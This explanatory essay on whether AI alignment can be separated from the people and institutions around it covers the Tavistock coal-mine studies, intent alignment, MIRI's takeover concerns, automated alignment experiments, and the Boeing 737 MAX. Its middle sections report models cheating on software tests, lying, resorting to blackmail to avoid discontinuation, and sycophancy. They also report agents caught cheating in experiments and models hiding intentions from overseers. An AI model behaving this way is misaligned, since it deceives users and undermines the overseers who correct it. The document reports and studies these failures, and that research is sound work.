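# Sociotechnical alignment: whether AI can be aligned apart from the people and institutions around it

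## What "alignment" and "sociotechnical" mean

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act in accordance with a stated target, such as its operator's intentions, a written specification or people's values. The word also refers to how well a system does so. Most of this work is done on the system itself, through its training data, training methods and pre-release tests. Sociotechnical alignment is, roughly, the view that such work cannot succeed, or cannot do enough good even if it succeeds, unless someone also shapes the people, organisations and rules around the system. Researchers disagree about this, and some of the disagreement comes from the terms themselves. "Sociotechnical" comes from research on British coal mining around 1950, while "alignment" comes from concerns about machines that learn, and authors now use the combined term for at least three different claims.

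### The coal mines

The Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research body that studies how groups behave, began work in coal mines in 1949. The industry had just been nationalised, and the country needed cheap coal. Eric Trist recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%. Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner then training at the Institute, published their account of the problem in 1951. They had interviewed twenty miners at length, as well as managers and trainers, according to *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* (Walker, Stanton and colleagues, 2008).

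Before mechanisation, small groups of miners each carried out the whole cycle of work and supervised themselves, because no outsider could watch them continuously at the coal face. Trist and Bamforth called this "responsible autonomy". Coal-cutting machinery then allowed mines to work one long face at a time, the "longwall" method, which managers organised like a factory. They split the job into single tasks, gave each man one, spread the tasks over successive shifts, and had supervisors coordinate the work. The miners on each shift now depended on how the previous shift had left the face, but had no stake in how they left it for the next.

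Later retellings often describe a fall in output; Walker and colleagues, for example, write of reduced productivity. Trist's own account is milder, saying only that the equipment did not bring all the expected gains.

Either way, the 1951 study could not separate the effect of the machines from the effect of the organisation that came with them. *Alternative Work Organizations*, which Trist, Higgin and colleagues revised from chapters of their 1963 book, came much closer by comparing two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On one face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own pay. On the other, 41 men worked as a single team, shared their pay equally and rotated through the tasks and shifts. On the divided face, the cuttermen, who were paid by the yard, left coal behind for others to dig out, and the men who shovelled coal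 set the roof supports without much thought for the men who would have to move them. About a quarter of all working time there went on extra work that one group had made for another, and nobody objected because they were paid for it. After an allowance for its poorer haulage, the divided face produced 78% of its estimated potential, compared with 95% for the single team. Absence was 20% on the divided face and 8% in the single team.

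This comparison covers only one pair of coal faces, and Trist and colleagues claimed only to have established the direction of the effect, "if not the magnitude". The single team had also chosen its own members and worked under a different pay agreement, so how the men divided the tasks cannot explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison found different results with the same machines, which the 1951 paper could not show.

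The Tavistock researchers drew the principle of joint optimisation from their work in the mines. Trist credits the wording to a colleague, Fred Emery, in the 1960s; the earlier phrase was "goodness of fit". The principle holds that people and equipment follow different laws but produce the outcome together, so optimising either one alone leaves the whole short of its best. Let $V(t, s)$ be how well the whole performs under technical arrangement $t$ and social arrangement $s$. If $V$ were a sum, $f(t) + g(s)$, engineers could choose the best machine, leave the organisation to somebody else, and lose nothing. Joint optimisation matters when the best choice of $t$ depends on $s$.

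People often state a stronger version of the principle, that improving only the technical part may make the whole worse. This doesn't follow from the notation alone, because a change that raises $V$ while $s$ stays fixed is an improvement by definition. The whole gets worse only if engineers measure the part instead of the whole (yards cut, say, instead of coal delivered), or if the new machine also changes the social arrangement. Both happened in the mines, where the evidence supports the weaker principle fairly well and makes the stronger one plausible.

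### A target for the machine

Writers on alignment usually trace the problem to a 1960 article by Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued that machines can produce things their makers did not put into them. Draughts programs of the time, for example, learned to beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of play. Wiener warned that if a learning machine trains for nuclear war on a game whose rules for victory differ from what the country actually wants, it may win on points at the expense of the country's survival. Similarly, a bottle factory run by a program for maximum productivity may make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener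 wrote that people who hand their purposes to such machines had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener's warning applies when people cannot interfere in time, either because the machine is too fast or because they lack the information to know that they should. People who quote the warning often leave out this condition. It means that people can be safe either by getting the purpose right or by staying able to step in. Wiener also thought the danger arose when two agencies foreign to each other were joined in pursuit of a common purpose. Trist, writing about miners and conveyor belts, similarly called the relation between people and equipment a "coupling of dissimilars", so the two traditions were closer at the start than they later became.

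Wiener did not say what it means to "really" desire a purpose. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, took up that question in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) and listed the things an AI system might align with: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests, or values. The differences between these become clear when someone tries to build a system.

A viewer types "quick dinners" into a video app. If the target is her instruction, the app may return any short video about dinner, including a ninety-second clip of a stew that takes four hours to cook. If the target is her intention, the app finds dishes she can make in half an hour. Gabriel distinguishes two kinds of preferences. Her revealed preferences are the ones her behaviour shows. If she seldom cooks and watches videos of other people's kitchen disasters until one in the morning, an app that aims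 at these preferences will show her those videos instead of dinners. Her informed preferences are the ones she would have if she knew the facts and thought clearly, and they might include an app that stops at eleven. Her interests are what is good for her whether she wants it or not, perhaps recipes with less salt because she has high blood pressure, which she ignores. If the target is values, meaning what the app morally ought to do, then other people matter too, such as the strangers whom the clips humiliate.

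Engineering skill can't settle which of these the app should aim at. A team that never discusses the target will still end up with one, probably revealed preferences, because clicks are easier to record than well-being. Each of these targets also depends on who the principal is, meaning the person or body on whose behalf the system acts and whose instructions or interests count. The principal might be the viewer, the company that runs the app or the advertisers who pay for it.

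Developers steer today's language models towards a target in two main ways, which they usually combine. In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers also write behaviour specifications, documents that state how the model should behave, and use them to produce training examples and grade the model's answers.

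Much technical writing narrows all this to intent alignment: the AI is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. That sense leaves out whether the operator wants anything good, and also whether the AI is competent enough to manage it. It fits most naturally where the AI is an agent, a system whose behaviour people can usefully explain by ascribing goals and beliefs to it. (In the industry, "AI agent" has a plainer meaning: a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line.)

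### Three claims under one name

Authors who call alignment "sociotechnical" may be asserting any of the following:

(a) The target is social, so choosing it is not a technical matter.

(b) The thing to align is the whole system of people, AI and institutions.

(c) The work needs social as well as technical methods.

Gabriel argued that choosing a target for alignment means finding principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse as fair, rather than discovering the one true morality and loading it into a machine. The Tavistock researchers met a practical form of the same difficulty, because they and the coal managers wanted to optimise different things. In a newly opened seam at Bamforth's old colliery, miners had rebuilt self-governing groups while using modern equipment, with high output and few accidents. The regional coal board stopped the research and objected to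 any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper. Trist's explanation was that the board feared losing power to the groups when it wanted tighter managerial control. When the team later sent the national board its report on the single-team faces, the board did not dispute the results but had other priorities.

A person can accept all of that and go no further. On this view, a legislature or a vote of the users chooses the target, engineers train the model to meet it by purely technical means, and the model is the only thing anyone aligns.

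The claim about the whole system concerns what has to meet the target. A sociotechnical system here means the people, machines, rules and organisations that together produce an outcome. An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and incentives, such as a company, a market, a court or a profession. In the video app, the ranking model may do exactly what its designers intend while video makers learn what it promotes and make more of it, and the outcome for viewers depends on both. Some authors go further and treat a firm made of people and AI systems as a composite agent, an agent made of other agents, which raises the question of whether a system whose parts are all aligned is itself aligned.

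But thinking in terms of whole systems requires neither a contested target nor a sociologist. In air traffic control, everyone agrees that aircraft should not collide, and pilots, controllers, radar and rules work together to prevent collisions. An engineer could hold that this whole system is the right thing to study, and also that mathematical models that treat the people as components are the only method needed.

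Alignment can require social science methods even when the aim is only to make one model follow one operator's intentions. Training from human feedback depends on human judgements. If the people who compare answers get tired, or favour confident answers over correct ones, the model learns from their mistakes. Finding out how often that happens is a job for psychologists and survey researchers, even if the target is obvious and the researcher has no interest in the institutions around the model.

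The three claims are not fully independent. If alignment work includes choosing the target, then anyone who thinks that choice is social will need a social method for making it, at least a vote or a consultation, so accepting (a) means accepting part of (c). The claims are fully independent only if "alignment" means hitting a target that someone else has chosen. But they are supported by different kinds of evidence. An accident that grew out of a company's incentives is evidence that the whole system matters, though it doesn't settle who should choose the target. Disagreement among users about what a model should say is evidence about the target, and is compatible with a purely technical fix once somebody has decided.

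### A complaint about the word

"Alignment" on its own is even more ambiguous. In an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI and human autonomy, Peli Grietzer (2024) counted six problems that different people call *the* alignment problem: preventing a takeover by AI agents; making AI reasoning intelligible to people; making AI reliable at the tasks that users or designers specify; ensuring that AI enhances human agency rather than eroding it; getting advanced agents to learn a human utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much people want them; and achieving good long-run outcomes for society.

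Grietzer complains that using a single word makes it easy for people to assume, without argument, that one of these contains the rest. Many mainstream researchers, for example, count steady gains in reliability as alignment work, while people who worry mainly about takeover dismiss the same gains as ordinary product development with a safety label. The two sides could usefully argue about whether reliability makes takeover less likely, but first they would have to notice that they disagree about this.

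The essay mainly argues against what Grietzer calls the Berkeley Model, named after a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. On this view, advanced AI agents either have a human utility function or have a motive to take over, so the whole task is to teach machines human values. Grietzer answers that people can treat their friends well without a full account of what their friends value, and that a machine could understand human values perfectly without caring about them. Another assumption of the model is that one group can choose the values while another works out how to instil them, whatever they are. Grietzer doubts that the work divides so cleanly, because a goal that is easy to express under one training method may be nearly impossible to express under another, so engineering decisions limit which goals society can choose. This is a problem for anyone who accepts only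 the claim about the target and wants to leave the rest to engineers.

None of this proves that the six problems are separate. Someone can still argue that value learning would solve the other five, and Grietzer grants that the Berkeley Model has serious arguments behind it. The complaint is that the vocabulary lets people skip making such arguments.

Grietzer comes close to accepting all three sociotechnical claims. He argues that the effects of the systems that matter soonest will come from a combination of a language model, its feedback training, the surrounding software, the interface and users' habits, and that the work requires both safety engineering and institutional reform. But he avoids calling the institutional half an "institutional alignment problem", because the phrase suggests that good institutions are a way of getting people to carry out a plan someone has already written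 down.

The position also assumes, as Grietzer states, that a company's profit motive can pass into its AI systems only if the company has at least minimal control over them. If nobody can steer the model, reforming the company will do little to change what the model does.

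## The case for treating alignment as a separate technical problem

This case depends on a narrow sense of alignment, which Paul Christiano called "intent alignment" in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021). His *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) explains it by comparing the AI to a human assistant. An assistant who buys apples because she believes her employer likes them is aligned with him even if he prefers oranges. Telling her about the oranges would make her a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because "aligned" describes her motives, not her knowledge or ability. By the same reasoning, an aligned AI can overlook a harmful side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

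Christiano defined alignment so narrowly because he thought that most of the problems this excluded, such as correcting an AI's moral errors, were much less urgent and would need completely different techniques. He didn't claim that the definition was precise. Nobody quite knows what "trying" means for a neural network, and he thought "what H wants", where H is the operator, was even harder to define. He counted clarifying that phrase as part of the alignment problem, so even his narrow version includes some philosophy.

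Christiano (2022), in *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*, used the same distinction to divide responsibilities. ChatGPT had just come out, and he worried that people who found such systems too cautious would come to think of alignment as making AI inoffensive. If researchers solve the technical problem, he argued, developers can decide whether their systems write sexual content or comment on politics, customers can choose the AI they like, and legislators can restrict what they think needs restricting. Christiano had opinions about these choices, but not as an alignment researcher. He made an exception for any system with a significant chance of killing everyone, and said he would campaign against its release. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10–20%.

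The 2018 essay defines an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its *operator* wants, while the 2022 essay says its *designer*. The change makes no difference when someone builds her own assistant, but with a commercial chatbot it determines whose wishes an aligned AI tries to follow when the company and the customer disagree.

### The argument in steps

The case for isolating the problem begins with the claim that an AI can end up not trying to do what anyone wants. This has already happened on a small scale. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who led alignment science at Anthropic, recalled that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on software tests, that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and that most models of that generation would resort to blackmail to prevent their own discontinuation. The companies were trying to get rid of this behaviour. A debate about whose values the models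 should follow would not have helped much, because hardly anyone wanted them to behave this way.

On this argument, such failures have technical causes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, describes itself as the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a technical problem. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, developers "grow" modern AI instead of designing it. They write a learning procedure that adjusts a network until its visible behaviour scores well, but they have no method for putting a particular goal inside the network or checking that it is there. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led people to nutritious food until junk food was invented. MIRI separates picking the right goal (outer alignment)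 from getting any chosen goal into the system (inner alignment). It considers inner alignment more fundamental, because a badly chosen goal can't cause harm until developers know how to give a system the goal they choose.

Leike reported some evidence that the causes are technical. To stop models from blackmailing people or behaving in similar ways, his colleagues made new training examples, new practice tasks and new data for the model that scores answers. The rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Here the training changed while the organisation stayed roughly the same, whereas the two coal faces used the same machinery but were organised differently. This comparison is looser, because successive models differ in many ways.

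But a technical cause can itself have a social cause. One of MIRI's three reasons to expect a superintelligence with the wrong goals is about organisations, namely that laboratories and researchers "are not approaching this problem in an effective and serious way."

The argument depends mainly on the premise that no institution can steer a system that nobody can steer. MIRI (2026) wrote that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds superhuman AI with present methods. A well-run democracy would fare no better than a reckless company, because neither could instill its goals in the AI. Grietzer's point about profit motives relies on the same premise. The argument is reasonable if one accepts that present methods fail, since a vote on what a system should do is worth little if the result has no effect on the system.

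Institutions that cannot steer an AI system can still decline to build it, and MIRI argues that they should. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for MIRI's governance team, proposes halting dangerous AI development until it can proceed safely. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not act aggressively. MIRI has treated alignment as a technical problem for longer than any other organisation, and its call for a treaty is consistent with that view because it offers the treaty as a temporary remedy for a problem it still considers technical.

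The last step, that researchers can and should isolate the problem, doesn't follow from the others. Technical alignment could be necessary for a good outcome and still be impossible to work on separately, if every useful experiment required knowing who would use the system and for what. Whether researchers can make progress without that knowledge is an empirical question.

### Progress on the model alone

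Alignment researchers have made a good deal of progress. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) describes researchers whose fears have eased. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, and David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

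In 2019 leading researchers still debated whether AI could ever understand human values, since the most impressive systems had learned by playing millions of games against themselves. Language models learn from human writing, so they pick up a working grasp of words like "helpful" and "harmful" before anyone starts to align them. As Grietzer pointed out, grasping a value isn't the same as acting on it. AI has also advanced in smaller steps than many people feared, so developers can correct one model's faults in the next. Researchers deliberately produce misbehaving models to practise on, and use weaker AI systems to help supervise stronger ones.

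The optimists inside the laboratories qualify their optimism. Boaz Barak (2026), in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, wrote that more capable models have also been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, called most current models "pretty well aligned". Leike described the work up to January 2026 as alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced.

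*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the most direct test of the isolated approach, and AI agents did the research. It covers ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's false belief) and power seeking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each attempt had about half an hour on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method did not count if it significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

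Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the distance to a perfect result it covered. On a test $b$ with a maximum of 1, that share is

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k)^{1/k}$, over three to five tests. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and does nothing on a third would score 33% with an ordinary average but scores zero with the geometric mean, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving on only one test.

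For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods did not eliminate the failures. In two of the runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that it isn't a direct comparison.

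In a smaller trial closer to what a laboratory does, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training examples for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

This is good evidence that people can isolate the alignment problems that somebody has already found a way to measure. Agents can't work on a failure that nobody has thought to measure, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important judgements are of a different kind, such as what test results imply about a system too dangerous to try out. Human opinion is unreliable there,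 so agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Because the agents have the same weights and training data, they may also make the same mistakes as each other. If ten checks each miss a danger one time in ten, they will all miss it once in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they have the same blind spot.

The study also takes the social questions as already settled. Its ten failures include revealing personal information where the model "should not" and letting a person's demographic group drive what the model writes. People disagree about both, and whoever picked the tests decided the matter for the experiment. The experiment had no customers or competitors, but it did have a small institution, in which the agents shared a forum for their results and other AI systems checked their code and looked for cheating,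 which turned up in 39 of 1,601 attempts. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 23% to 17%, though they ran each arrangement only once.

### Objections from inside the field

In June 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that whether a technical advance in safety or alignment helps humanity always depends on the social setting. An AI that obeys its user will help a user who wants to build something dangerous. Tools for understanding a model's internals help developers build the next model faster, and companies ship products sooner whenever they get better at making AI do what they want. Critch did not conclude that such work is bad, since faster development can sometimes be safer, for example if it prevents a stockpile of unused computing power that a later AI could suddenly exploit. He argued that researchers can't tell whether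 their work will help without some idea of who will receive it and what those people will do.

One reader replied that this depends on the definition of alignment. If an obedient AI destroys the world on somebody's orders, people have successfully aligned it and things have still gone wrong. The reader added that working on obedience alone still makes sense if badly specified goals are a much larger danger than an AI obeying the wrong people, because more obedience then helps on average.

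The first half of this exchange is about terminology. Christiano's definition already allows an aligned AI to build an unaligned one, so he and Critch can describe the same disaster and differ only over whether to call it an alignment problem. The second half is about substance, because the reader's defence depends on an estimate of which danger is larger, and that estimate requires a view of who will control AI and what they will want. Such a view is a social model, even if a crude one, and that is all Critch was asking for.

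A commenter on Christiano's 2022 essay raised a stronger version of the objection, suggesting that AI controlled by a few people might be worse than extinction. Christiano replied that the danger comes mainly from AI making human labour less valuable, so that an oppressive state needs fewer people to run it. He said those who fear this should oppose the harmful uses, or AI development itself, "rather than hoping that no one can control AI." He also doubted that any technique could let AI serve humanity's overall values without also letting it serve a smaller group's. If he is right, researchers can't prevent the abuse of alignment by choosing a different technique, so other safeguards are needed.

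In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger raised a problem that remains however alignment is defined. A badly aligned system is useless, so nobody has much reason to deploy it. As it improves, it becomes useful well before it becomes trustworthy, and Krueger calls this middle stretch the "ditch of danger". A developer who deploys a system at this stage collects the profit while everyone shares the risk. He imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and hardly any of that loss falls on the owner.

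Let $q$ be the chance that one deployed system causes a disaster and $D$ the number of deployments, so the expected number of disasters is $Dq$. Better alignment lowers $q$ but also raises $D$, so the expected number falls only if $q$ shrinks by a larger factor than $D$ grows. Suppose ten firms use a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. If researchers make it ten times safer and ten thousand firms then use it, the expected number of disasters rises from 0.01 to 1. These numbers are invented, and Krueger offers no measurements of his own. Better alignment could lead to more disasters in this way, but nobody has yet shown that it usually does.

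Optimists can answer that developers learn through deployment. Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer, writes that alignment has turned out easier than expected because people can fail at it many times and still be fine. That argument works for failures people can recover from, but Krueger was talking about those they can't. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI whom Transformer also cites, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers the risk "very elastic to how much people try."

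Krueger's argument depends on alignment being a distinct property that can improve while incentives stay the same. The concept therefore survives these objections, and it is useful because the place to look for why a model lies to its users is its training. But the objections do refute the idea that researchers can leave the use of their work to others and still be confident that it does good. Christiano never quite held that idea, since he made an exception for systems that might kill everyone. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how likely misaligned AI is compared with the abuse of aligned AI, and how much faster companies deploy AI when alignment improves.

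### One technical problem or several

Treating alignment as a separate technical problem also assumes that it is a single problem. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three ideals that researchers call alignment. Under Task Reliability, an AI is aligned if it competently does what its developers or users want. Under Social Judiciousness, it must not create or worsen harmful trends in the society that uses it. Under Takeover Avoidance, it must not pursue undesirable effects in the world, as a powerful system with hidden goals might. Christiano's intent alignment doesn't match any of them. It requires less than Task Reliability because it excludes competence, and an AI that faithfully served a malicious operator would be intent-aligned but fail Social Judiciousness and Takeover Avoidance.

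Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals can conflict. A video app that maximises clicks may be reliable and also addictive. That conflict is between a technical aim and a social one, but others arise entirely within engineering. Training a model to make fewer false statements makes it more reliable, yet may also make it more aware of its own situation, which would help a model with hidden goals deceive its overseers. Similarly, a developer who trains a model to keep its written reasoning inoffensive may teach it to hide its intentions.

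Jha and colleagues argue that researchers who neglect the danger of an AI takeover disagree with others about facts, rather than merely valuing different things. Almost nobody wants a takeover, they reason, so these researchers must find it implausible. That conclusion is too strong, since a person can believe in the danger and still work on present harms because she sees a way to reduce them. Jha and colleagues also infer that if an intervention helps one ideal and damages another, no single ideal can unite them. But a drug can help the heart and harm the kidneys without showing that health is two unrelated goals. Their examples do show that there may be no single direction that counts as "more aligned", and that somebody has to weigh one improvement against another.

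Jha and colleagues leave how often the aims collide in practice as a question for future experiments, and say they have found no published argument that the ideals broadly support one another. Chen and colleagues have since provided some evidence. In week-long runs on two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, their agents reduced all ten failures together, even though these ranged across reliability, social harm and power seeking. The rules rejected any method that made a model better at noticing tests or more inclined to refuse harmless requests. The aims were compatible enough for one training process to serve them all, once people had decided which side effects to forbid. A different developer might accept more refusals in exchange for less power seeking, and the experiment does not address which choice would be better.

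## The case that safety belongs to the whole system

Many researchers think that testing a model on its own, as Chen and colleagues did, cannot show that it is safe. They argue that safety comes from equipment, people and organisations working together, so nobody can certify a model as safe without saying who will use it, for what, and who can stop it. Most of them say "safety" where others say "alignment". Their view comes mainly from engineers who investigate accidents and researchers who study fairness in automated decisions.

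### Accidents in which the parts work

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the engineering version of this argument by studying accidents in aviation and other industries that rely on software. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI. One is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A reliable part does what its specification requires, but the specification may be wrong. Leveson traced nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

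Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts where crimes will happen. Even if its developers remove every bias they can measure in its output, officers will still make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and those arrests become training data for the next version. Changing the model alone won't break that loop, because it also depends on where officers patrol.

Leveson turned her approach into a procedure, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst begins with a loss that people want to prevent, such as deaths, and then looks for hazards, meaning states of the system that will lead to the loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Two aircraft flying too close together is a hazard, but fog isn't, because no designer can eliminate it. Each hazard implies a constraint, such as a minimum distance between aircraft.

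Next, the analyst maps the controllers that enforce the constraint, which may be programs, people, departments or regulators. Every controller needs a goal, a model of how the process behaves, and ways to observe and act on the process. Accidents often happen when that model is wrong. The controller may then take an unsafe action, fail to take a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late.

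### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. Dobbe briefly mentions them as a failure of safety culture and blames a calibration algorithm, which is not quite what went wrong. His four conditions for a controller explain the crashes better than his summary of them.

In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the loss is the deaths, and the hazard is an aircraft whose nose points further down than the pilots can correct. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS. When a sensor reported too steep an angle to the airflow, MCAS brought the nose down by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessor so that pilots would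 not need simulator training.

MCAS was a controller with poor observation because it relied on one angle sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. When that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots corrected this, it could push again, and the pushes added up. In an exchange among safety engineers to which Ladkin (2020) contributed, one engineer wrote that the software seemed to have met its requirements, but that the requirements specified unsafe behaviour. The people who wrote them had apparently considered only a single push. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, however, states that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. Both can be true if the software met its detailed requirements but those violated a broader one, such as that MCAS must not interfere with the pilots' flying.

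The pilots could cut power to the stabiliser motor with a pair of switches, but they did not know how MCAS worked. Boeing had removed references to it from the pilots' documents and rejected an indicator light. It also assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds.

Boeing's engineers controlled the design, but their model of it went out of date. They first tested MCAS in a simulator with a stabiliser movement of 0.6 degrees and classed a malfunction as "major". That class allows about one failure in 100,000 flight hours, which a single device can usually achieve. A "catastrophic" failure must be rarer than one in a billion hours. Later tests showed that MCAS was too weak at low speeds, so Boeing extended it to those speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Ladkin, relying on the congressional findings, says Boeing changed the conditions that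 activated MCAS without redoing the hazard analysis or informing the regulator.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could refuse to certify the aircraft, but it depended on Boeing for much of what it knew about it. The House committee called the FAA's oversight of MCAS fragmented. Commercial pressure affected several of these controllers at once, because teaching pilots about MCAS made the MAX look less like the aircraft they already knew how to fly.

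The angle sensors gave false readings, so a faulty part did contribute to this accident. The repair was also largely technical. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* reports that MCAS now needs agreement between two sensors and can never take so much control that the pilot can't fly the aircraft. Its writer thinks that correct rules for resetting MCAS would have been enough to make it safe. The systems analysis explains why nobody made a fairly simple repair in time, even if a sceptic could conclude that Boeing simply had a bad component. Testing the code against its detailed instructions would not have revealed the danger, and several groups that might have caught it each lacked information that another group had.

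### A court that buys a program

The second source is research on fairness in machine learning. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argued that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as courts, and that computer scientists are wrong to treat it as a property of a program. They described five errors, which they called traps. Their main example is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court if released before trial. A judge sees the score before deciding whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention.

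The "framing trap" is to analyse the program without the judge who uses it. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its program will rate equal shares of two groups as high-risk, and it rates 30 of every 100 defendants in each group that way. Judges then give ten of the high-risk defendants in the first group the benefit of the doubt and detain the rest. The court detains 20 people from the first group and 30 from the second, even though the program still meets the vendor's guarantee.

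A designer can avoid this by modelling how the judges in one court respond, but the program is then harder to reuse in the next county, where judges and local concerns differ. Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, and Selbst and colleagues call the resulting error the "portability trap".

The "formalism trap" is the mistake of assuming that a formula can settle what fairness means. Suppose a program flags defendants it predicts will miss court. In one group, 50 of every 100 defendants would miss court, and the program flags 40 people, 30 of them correctly. In another, 20 of every 100 would miss court, and it flags 16, 12 of them correctly. In both groups, 75% of the flags are correct, and the program catches 60% of the people who would miss court. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would have turned up (20%), and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%).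 If the underlying rates differ, no imperfect program can equalise all three measures at once.

ProPublica and the makers of COMPAS, a risk score, disagreed about whether the score was fair. ProPublica objected that its error rates differed across groups, and the company replied that it was equally accurate across groups. A mathematical proof can show that these definitions of fairness conflict, but not which one to use. Fairness also depends on reasons and procedures, which these formulas leave out. For example, firing someone because of her race is illegal, even though firing her for another reason may be legal.

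Introducing the program also changes how the court works, and overlooking this is the "ripple effect trap". Judges may defer to a number because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it. If the court later uses similar scores for sentencing, judges may give more weight to locking up dangerous people than to rehabilitating them, because a score can measure how dangerous someone is but not whether they could be rehabilitated.

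Finally, the "solutionism trap" is assuming that the court needs a program at all. If people miss court mainly because they are poor, paying their bus fares might work better than predicting who won't appear.

These arguments are mostly conceptual, and Selbst and colleagues don't measure how much harm each error causes. They concede that nobody can model everyone who affects a court, and they make the modest recommendation to include at least one social element along with the technical ones. Dobbe offers a slightly more helpful engineering rule, which is to draw the boundary wide enough to include the conditions that lead to accidents and that designers can partly control. Under either approach, an analyst has to judge where the system ends, and one who stops at the wrong place will miss the same things as one who looked only at the model.

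In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, extended the argument to advanced AI. They noted that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, which, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute, said it was "hiring technical AI experts into government at start-up speed". Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI, including future ones.

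That is a stronger claim than the five traps support. Selbst and colleagues showed how a technical guarantee can fail to hold in a court, which isn't evidence about how to stop an AI from deceiving its developer. Their work does support asking the question in the title, since whoever defines safety also decides which harms count. Lazar helped organise a workshop that November. According to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), it brought together researchers on AI safety and on fairness and accountability to discuss present and future harms.

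### One email, two purposes

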